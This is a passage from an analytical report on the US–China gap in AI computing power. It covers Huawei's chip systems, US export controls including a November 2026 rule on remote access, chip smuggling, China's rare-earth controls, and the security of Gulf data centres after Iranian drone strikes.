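People who expect China to catch up argue for comparing whole systems rather than single chips. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Huawei can combine weaker chips into strong systems through optical links, shared memory and better software. Huawei's new SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and the 2027 SuperPoD is due to join 15,488.

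A full SuperPoD of Ascend 950s has about 23 times the peak compute of an Nvidia rack but uses 114 times as many chips. Any chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. In a SuperPoD, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows real work. Building larger systems also does not increase the total supply of chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

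The optimists' best evidence is LongCat 2.0, a model that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan designed around Chinese hardware. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, according to a common rule. For LongCat's 35 trillion training tokens, that gives about 10²⁵ calculations, one thirty-third of what the model would need if it used all its parameters for every token.

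Meituan also stored common word patterns in a large table, so that the chips could look them up instead of calculating them. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. But Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how much of the chips' capacity it used, and LongCat is well behind frontier models. American laboratories can also use this kind of design to save compute.

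Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could do a training run of K3's size in about 49 days, and that the same number of GB300s would take about five days. The final run may use a fifth or less of all the compute a new model needs, so a laboratory would have to reserve its cluster for much of a year, which is slow and expensive but possible. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

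For the longer term, Huawei is betting on LogicFolding, a new chip design that stacks layers of processor circuits so that two layers from SMIC's older process hold as many transistors as one layer from a newer process. Huawei reports that the design raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, and China already has a strong chip-packaging industry. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a possible way around SMIC's limits.

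AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips. They give off far more heat, and a stack works only if every layer does. In Epoch AI's example, half of the two-layer phone chips from a production line would work, but only about 1% of the largest AI chips from the same production line would. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030 and hopes by 2031 to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, which is much denser than anything SMIC can print. Nvidia expects to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

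### Results that would prove the optimists right

The clearest proof that China can close the gap would be a model trained from the start on Chinese chips that came within a few months of the American frontier on hidden tests. Its developer would need to publish the number of chips, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity used. LongCat has met the hardware requirement but not the one for quality.

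Epoch AI's forecast implies that in 2028 Huawei will use Chinese memory to make chips with the computing power of about 1 million Nvidia H100s. If Huawei made the equivalent of three or four million, the forecast would have badly underestimated either the Chinese memory maker CXMT or Huawei's designs, although Nvidia would still be far ahead. Large sales of Huawei chips abroad would be an earlier sign that the forecast was too low, because Huawei would have little reason to export them while Chinese customers were still waiting.

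To show that its large systems can close the gap, Huawei would need independent tests in which a SuperPoD trains a big model with little time lost to communication between chips. To show the same for LogicFolding, it would have to ship hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips that use the technique, preferably before 2030. If Chinese laboratories could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and still trained their leading models on Ascend, Huawei would have closed the gap that matters to its customers, regardless of peak speeds.

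## Whether export controls protect the American lead

China is short of advanced chips, memory and lithography machines largely because American law restricts their sale. Changing that law can affect China's computing power faster than building a new factory can, and Washington made two large changes in 2026. In January it created a legal way to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In November it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced chips abroad.

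### What the controls cover and whom they reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. The rules cover AI chips and the servers that contain them, high-bandwidth memory, and the machines and software that factories need to make advanced chips. A company needs a licence to send any of these to China. For most of them, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant can justify an exception.

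BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, as do some slower chips that fit enough performance into a small area of silicon.

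TSMC makes nearly all of these chips in Taiwan, so a limit on exports from American soil would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule covers them by giving the United States authority over items made abroad with American technology or software, or in factories that rely on American equipment, as every factory that makes leading AI chips does. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* covers chips "destined to any location worldwide", as well as designs that Chinese companies send to foreign factories. In December 2024 BIS extended its authority to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

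The controls depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips even if it operates in a country such as Malaysia. BIS confirmed this in guidance on 31 May 2026, after its retreat from a later rule had left some doubt, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. In October 2023 BIS also added 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips to its blacklist, the Entity List. Foreign factories have since needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

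### From the first ban to the H200

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 and of the tools for making advanced chips. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The first rule restricted chips based on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so were legal to sell. Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of them.

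CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on connection speed, which manufacturers could easily understate or leave adjustable. A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits and extended controls to the A800 and H800. The limits on tools, which were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres, also had a visible failure in September 2023, when Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC.

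BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but did not repeal it.

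On 8 December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell there at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer chips do not.

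The conditions for selling the chips to China are strict. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Applications to export to Chinese companies' sites outside China still face a presumption of denial.

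### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS said in a 2009 opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

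BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule filed on 16 November, took effect three days later. Its main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the sender knows that the site will supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

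"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take over six months to complete the final training run of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, a model well behind the frontier. The limit therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and for serving customers, but hardly enough to train a large model.

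An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because BIS adds their chips together. The limit applies regardless of who first bought the chips or for what purpose. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after the chips arrive, its owner or operator then needs a licence.

Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has little direct power over a data centre in Johor or Bangkok, but the threat matters because the owner will want more Nvidia chips.

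The second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so Microsoft can keep supplying its data centres in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor can. The Commerce Department may add other countries, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under American export law and blacklisting of the companies involved. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

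The export controls exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. The Commerce Department considers them less dangerous than advanced AI models. The exemption could be hard to police, since a social media company can train a language model on the same chips that rank its videos. A narrower exemption gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

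The rule also affects factories such as TSMC. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in restricted countries. A proxy company that ordered chips for Huawei, as one did in Taiwan, would find it harder to pass them off as uncontrolled chips.

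BIS formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule on worldwide chip access, including its control on model weights. But it kept its authority over foreign-made chips anywhere in the world, without which the new limits on data centres abroad would have little force.

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, over a third of all the compute they can use. To stay below the limit, they would have to spread that capacity across more than 1,300 unlinked data centres. Full enforcement would therefore hurt Chinese developers badly. But the rule applies to chips sent abroad, so Chinese companies appear to remain free to rent chips inside the United States. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS clearer power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act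 Means for Export Controls Compliance* (2026).

### How Megaspeed changed the policy

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). Officials have also looked into whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with American export law.

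Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four government agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Days before the new rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Huang had been the most influential advocate of selling to China. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the revelations had cast doubt on his argument and moved policy towards tighter controls.

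The BIS press release (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy at the State Department, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted publication. Commerce will still decide the licence applications. Case-by-case review gives it wide discretion, so the rule could be much weaker in practice than on paper.

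### The argument for restricting sales

McGuire's premise in *China's AI Chip Deficit* is that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity. This overstates China's position, given how far its models trail, but China is short of compute. DeepSeek has repeatedly named the shortage as its biggest constraint. The compute used in a frontier training run has also grown about fourfold a year since 2018, so a country whose supply grows more slowly falls further behind.

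McGuire's argument also requires that China cannot make the missing chips itself. Epoch AI supports him, estimating that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Finally, the controls must keep out chips that China would otherwise buy. Before 2022 Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. If China bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, whereas ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can now use 2.8 million in total, including smuggled and rented chips. Chinese companies might not spend that much, since American cloud companies invest about seven times as much as they do in AI data centres. McGuire replies that Chinese spending is low mainly because there are too few chips to buy.

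CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. That would be enough to match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. On this argument, controls will work only later, when a single model needs millions of chips and China can no longer gather enough by combining smuggled, slowed-down and domestic ones.

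Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the controls are having an effect. China's large sites, such as Huawei's at Horinger, are still far smaller than the largest American site. CSIS warns that China may disguise large clusters as ordinary industry or train models across several sites, so larger concentrations may exist. But Chinese developers would hardly have rented so much computing capacity in Southeast Asia if they had enough at home.

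### What three million H200s would do

McGuire estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. He used optimistic assumptions about Huawei to avoid exaggerating the effect of the imports. Epoch AI's later figures lead to a similar conclusion. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times what the largest data centre in the world held when McGuire wrote.

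The January rule would not allow China three million H200s, however, because Nvidia would have to ship six million to American customers. McGuire cites figures that imply Nvidia made about 2.3 million AI chips in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, and that only a fifth of the 2025 chips were from the H200's generation. Even if all the 2024 chips and that fifth of the 2025 chips had been H200s shipped to American customers, the cap for China would be about 1.6 million. The true cap is probably well below that, because some of those chips were H100s and many went to other countries.

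Actual sales were much smaller still. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the H200's generation to China in its third quarter. The company then stopped shipping them and left such sales out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that revenue would equal about 80,000 H200s, less than 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario.

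The weak orders reflect a decision by the Chinese government rather than a lack of interest from Chinese companies. Huawei could not meet demand at home, and Beijing was holding up the cleared H200s in Hong Kong. McGuire interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of H20s as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing also held back most of the H200s, which were much better. It may be waiting for Nvidia's newest generation, but it now seems at least as likely that it is protecting Huawei's market.

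### The argument for selling

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China argue first that sales keep Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia's software. Developers who train their models on Nvidia chips write programs with the company's CUDA tools, and moving that work to Huawei's chips is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers can keep buying from Nvidia, they have less reason to help Huawei improve its own tools. Continued sales also let the United States threaten to cut off the supply.

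DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips is good evidence that switching away from American chips is hard. But selling American chips to China can keep its developers dependent on CUDA only if China accepts the chips, and in 2026 its government mostly refused them. DeepSeek has since published software for running its models on Huawei hardware.

The next premise, that Chinese revenue pays for American research, is weak at present. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2% of its quarterly revenue, which doubled in a year without a large Chinese market. As long as customers elsewhere will buy every chip Nvidia can make, selling one to China brings in little extra money because it replaces a sale to someone else. The premise would be stronger if the autumn's fall in AI shares led American companies to cut their orders.

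The strongest argument from supporters of chip sales to China is that bans speed up Chinese substitutes by reserving the market for them. China's chip and memory makers are expanding, and Huawei has a programme to remove American parts and design software from its whole supply chain. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the 2023 controls a bet that time and innovation favour the United States even as China accelerates substitution. Chinese planners wanted self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

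Banning chip sales to China gives Huawei more customers, while banning sales of chipmaking tools limits how many chips Huawei can make for them. Someone who accepts the substitution argument could therefore support selling H200s to China while refusing it advanced lithography machines and memory. That was roughly American policy from January 2026, but it had little chance to work because Beijing blocked most of the chips.

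Huang also argued to Trump that American companies selling abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals there. American companies face little Chinese competition in third countries for now. McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and Huawei has too few chips to export many. Selling H200s to China might increase that competition, because each Nvidia chip installed in China could free a Huawei chip for export.

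### Smuggling cases

Early evasion was simple. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition company, rented A100 chips through third parties, and others bought banned parts through intermediaries. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, also blacklisted, obtained American chips too.

Later cases involved much larger sums. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. In December 2025, on the same day that Trump approved H200 sales, the US Justice Department announced a case in Texas over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

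If all those goods were chips at $30,000 each and all reached China, the two cases would account for about 18,000 chips, a small fraction of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Either other large cases make up much of the difference, or investigators have missed most of the trade. Either way, the controls raised the price of chips in China and delayed deliveries but did not come close to stopping them.

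Megaspeed's business shows why the Commerce Department changed its approach. A company that can lawfully rent out thousands of chips in Malaysia has less need to smuggle them. Restricting rentals could make smuggling more attractive, which is presumably why the same rule also requires licences for Singapore and its neighbours.

### The model gap while the rules changed

If export controls had a quick and simple effect, Chinese models should have fallen behind when the rules tightened and caught up when the rules loosened.

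| Period | American policy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to May 2024 | Best chips banned, with slowed-down versions legal until late 2023 | Up to 14 months |
| End of 2025 | Memory and more tools under control, worldwide rule not enforced | About 8 months |
| First half of 2026 | H200 licences available, few chips delivered | 6 to 8 months |
| July 2026 | Unchanged | About 5 months (Kimi K3) |
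| Late October to 8 December 2026 | Remote access restricted from 19 November | American lead up from 12 to 18 points |

Chinese models gained ground from 2024 to mid-2026, even though the written rules mostly became stricter. Critics can cite this as a failure of the controls, but China's actual supply of compute grew throughout the period because of smuggling, H20 chips and rented capacity. Reuters reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres serving Chinese AI companies while the 2025 rule went unenforced. Distillation of American models also helped, and chip controls could not prevent it.

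Chips also take a long time to affect models. A laboratory has to install them, run months of experiments and then train the model, so Kimi K3 reflects the hardware that Moonshot could use in 2025 and early 2026. The November rule therefore cannot have caused much of the recent widening of the American lead, which came mainly from a burst of American releases. The rule's effects should appear in 2027. One way to check for them is to see whether the waits between Moonshot's major models get longer, as the company has warned, although it wants the rule relaxed and so has reason to exaggerate the harm.

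### China's controls on rare earths and magnets

China can retaliate by restricting materials that American industry needs. It quickly responded to the December 2024 chip rule by limiting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and for magnets containing them. The elements included dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong in hot motors. Within two months, some car makers had to pause production because magnets had not arrived.

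In October 2025 China adopted the American practice of controlling goods made abroad. It announced that such goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, with extra scrutiny for those used in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it (Federal Register, 2025). China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

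American controls on chip exports act more slowly than Chinese controls on magnet exports. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer buy Nvidia chips can still use the ones it installed last year, while a motor factory uses up magnets every day and may stop within weeks without new supplies. New mines, refineries and magnet plants outside China will reduce China's leverage over several years, but China will also be making better chips by then.

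Rare earths therefore limit how far Washington can tighten export controls. The clearest case is the suspended blacklist rule, which the United States gave up in return for access to materials. The threat of losing that access did not prevent the November rule, which came out as Trump was travelling to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry warned the next day of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

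### Why chip controls barely affect robots and drones

American chip controls apply mainly to the large processors in data centres, whereas drones and robots carry small computers. The Nvidia computer that Unitree has offered on its G1 robot is far below the controls' performance limits. Most of the other parts in drones and robots come from China, and when a country restricts supplies in this industry, it is usually China.

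The controls could slow Chinese robot makers only in training, which needs data-centre chips, but the amounts needed are still modest. A robot maker could rent 750 H100s from a foreign data centre without a licence, just under the new limit, provided the site had no other Chinese customers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3.3 million a quarter. Unitree could afford this, having spent around $19 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026. The limit will start to constrain robot makers if their models grow as large as language models.

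## Whether the United States can rely on computing power in the Gulf

American export rules also determine how many advanced chips reach the Gulf, where American companies plan some of their largest foreign data centres. Those sites will add to American strength only if they can keep running through a war and Chinese developers cannot use them. Both conditions were in doubt in 2026. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and by the end of November the US government had changed its chip rules for the region twice.

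### The bargain of May 2025

On a tour of the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump agreed to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Reuters reported at the time that about a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with sites in the UAE. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American AI infrastructure, and chip deliveries were to keep pace with that investment. This condition delayed the first licences. In autumn 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that the two governments still had not settled the UAE's commitments.

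The Gulf's investment promises are hard to believe in full. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) puts the pledges from Trump's tour at more than $2 trillion. The whole Gulf invested $313 billion abroad in 2024, and at that rate the pledges would take all of its foreign investment for over six years.

The chips also came with security conditions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the region's chip deals all contain rules on guarding the chips, on remote access and on checking who the customers are. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

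### Chips licensed and chips delivered

| Date | Buyer | What Washington allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Stargate UAE | Several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies | Purchases without a licence |
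| November 2026 | Qatar's national AI company, Qai | Up to 100,000 advanced chips through 2028 |
| November 2026 | American-run data centres in Qatar | Up to 200,000 advanced chips through 2028 |

Announced purchases far exceed these permissions. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips on the day it received approval for 35,000. Deliveries have been smaller still. The UAE's first batch arrived in spring 2026, about a year after the bargain, and Humain expected to start installing about 27,000 chips in the last quarter.

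In the UAE, construction has probably limited computing power more than the quota has. The processor in a GB300 matches about 2.5 H100s, so a year's quota of 500,000 would equal 1.25 million H100s. At the efficiency expected of Stargate UAE's first phase, those 500,000 processors would need about 1 gigawatt. G42's data-centre subsidiary finished 300 megawatts of AI sites in the 19 months after the bargain, which is too little for even one year's quota.

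### How the 2026 rules treat Gulf buyers

The July rule moved the UAE into a group of countries that get easier treatment under American export law. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the American companies that no longer need a licence to bring advanced chips into the country: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption also covers G42, Core42 and Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned companies, still need a licence.

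One stated reason for the change was the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the country's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. The war thus made Washington more willing to allow chip exports to the UAE, even as it made data centres there less safe.

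G42 and Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. The rule does not define an American company, but the deadline helps explain why G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American investors.

The November rule on remote access singled out five countries for a high risk of diversion, none of them a Gulf state. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman were already in a group of countries that need licences, and Morrison Foerster note that the rule restored the licence requirement for that group.

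The new limit on serving Chinese companies applies in the Gulf, even to buyers that need no licence. Under the July rule, exemptions do not override American controls on how a buyer uses the chips, and the November limit is such a control. G42 can therefore buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, but it needs permission if Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s at its linked data centres. The penalties BIS threatens for countries that tolerate evasion would also put the UAE's July gains at risk.

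### G42's break with China

G42's early business relied heavily on China. It used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 tests, and invested in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42.

By then G42 had begun to shift from China toward the United States. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both countries. Two months later its investment fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped to shape.

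G42's break with China may be incomplete. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company in Sheikh Tahnoun's network, reportedly took over the fund that had held the ByteDance stake. A sale of shares by G42 also does not limit the Chinese ties of other companies the sheikh controls. But removing Huawei equipment from G42's data centres is a real concession, because it closes one route by which a Chinese supplier could have gained access to American technology.

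### Stolen chips, rented chips and copied weights

Thieves or smugglers could physically move chips from the Gulf to China. This is unlikely at a site like Stargate UAE, where the chips sit in heavy racks that an inspector can count and an American company runs the computers. Small trading companies are a bigger worry. The UAE is a centre of world shipping, and its intermediaries already help Ukrainian manufacturers get around Chinese limits on drone parts. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an export control officer in the country and still requires licences for buyers it has not approved. Supporters of the Chip Security Act in Congress want advanced chips to be able to report their location, which would help trace chips that leave an approved building.

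Chinese companies could also rent computing power without moving any chips. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, Mattone (2026) reports that critics of the July rule feared G42's capacity would end up leased to Beijing. The fear was reasonable at the time, because American export law did not yet cover renting and only the conditions in G42's agreements restricted it. The November rule brought large rentals under the law. Enforcing it depends on knowing who the customers are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. Enforcement will take more work if Peng Xiao succeeds in making AI services an Emirati export, an ambition he set out in October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

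Copied model weights would be the hardest loss to reverse. To serve users from a data center in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load its models' weights onto computers there. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single storage drive. Counting the chips at the site would not reveal that the weights had been copied. The United States no longer has an export control on model weights, so protection depends mainly on the operator's security and on the physical and remote-access conditions in the chip deals. The operator can also keep its strongest models in the United States, which would reduce both the risk and the value of the site.

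American operators are the main safeguard against all these leaks. Washington reserved two-thirds of Qatar's chips for them, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE. Such operators have strong reasons to protect their models and obey American law, but they do not control the host country's police, its power supply or the loyalty of every local employee.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

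Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site. Both accounts could be true, since a drone aimed at the site may have come down beside it.

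The damage took the sites offline and interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Cloud companies normally build several data centres in a region so that the others can take over if one fails, but this works poorly when an enemy can hit two on the same morning. Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict, which suggests that it did not expect quick repairs or an early end to the danger.

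Fars said the attack was meant to find out how the centres supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The US military runs some of its work on AWS, and news organisations reported that it used Anthropic's Claude on AWS during its strikes on Iran. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these sites held military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life, and the choice of commercial sites fits those aims at least as well as the stated one.

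After the attack, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Oracle and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE, so the campus would be an obvious target in another war.

The laws of war offer data centres little protection. They prohibit attacks on data centres that serve only civilians, but can allow attacks on those that also serve an army if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker usually cannot tell the two apart, because cloud companies keep their customer lists private and move work between buildings.

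Data centres are also fragile. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that destroying some of a data centre's chillers, the machines that cool it, can take the whole site offline. Chillers usually stand outdoors, and a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can wreck them. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE cost about $7.6 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price.

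A bank can move its software to another country within days, but a large AI site is harder to replace because its users would need an equal number of idle AI chips elsewhere, and few companies keep many idle. Losing Stargate UAE's first phase, about 1% of the world's AI compute, would be expensive for OpenAI but tolerable for the United States. Losing the full 5-gigawatt campus would be more serious if the United States had come to depend on it.

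### Building and borrowing after the attacks

The war has mostly changed Gulf projects rather than stopped them. The first buildings of Stargate UAE are finished, though officials are likely to spread out the rest of the campus. In October Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia wants to sell chips there, so it would be unlikely to say otherwise, but the finished buildings support her statement.

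Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one attack but give the UAE more places to defend. Chris McGuire told the Guardian that building further in the Middle East might mean providing data centres with missile defence. The sites would still share some weak points, including the undersea cables that carry their traffic. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement renewed its threats during the war.

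Even without another attack, the danger could raise costs, most of all through insurance and finance. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves. If insurance and higher interest together added 1.25% of a 1-gigawatt site's cost each year, they would cancel out the roughly $0.47 billion the site saves through cheap electricity.

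Sovereign wealth funds can absorb such costs, and at Stargate UAE, G42 would probably bear much of the financial loss from an attack because it is expected to own the chips. But G42 and Humain are both looking for outside investors, who will want a return that reflects the risk.

### Would a refusal send the Gulf to China?

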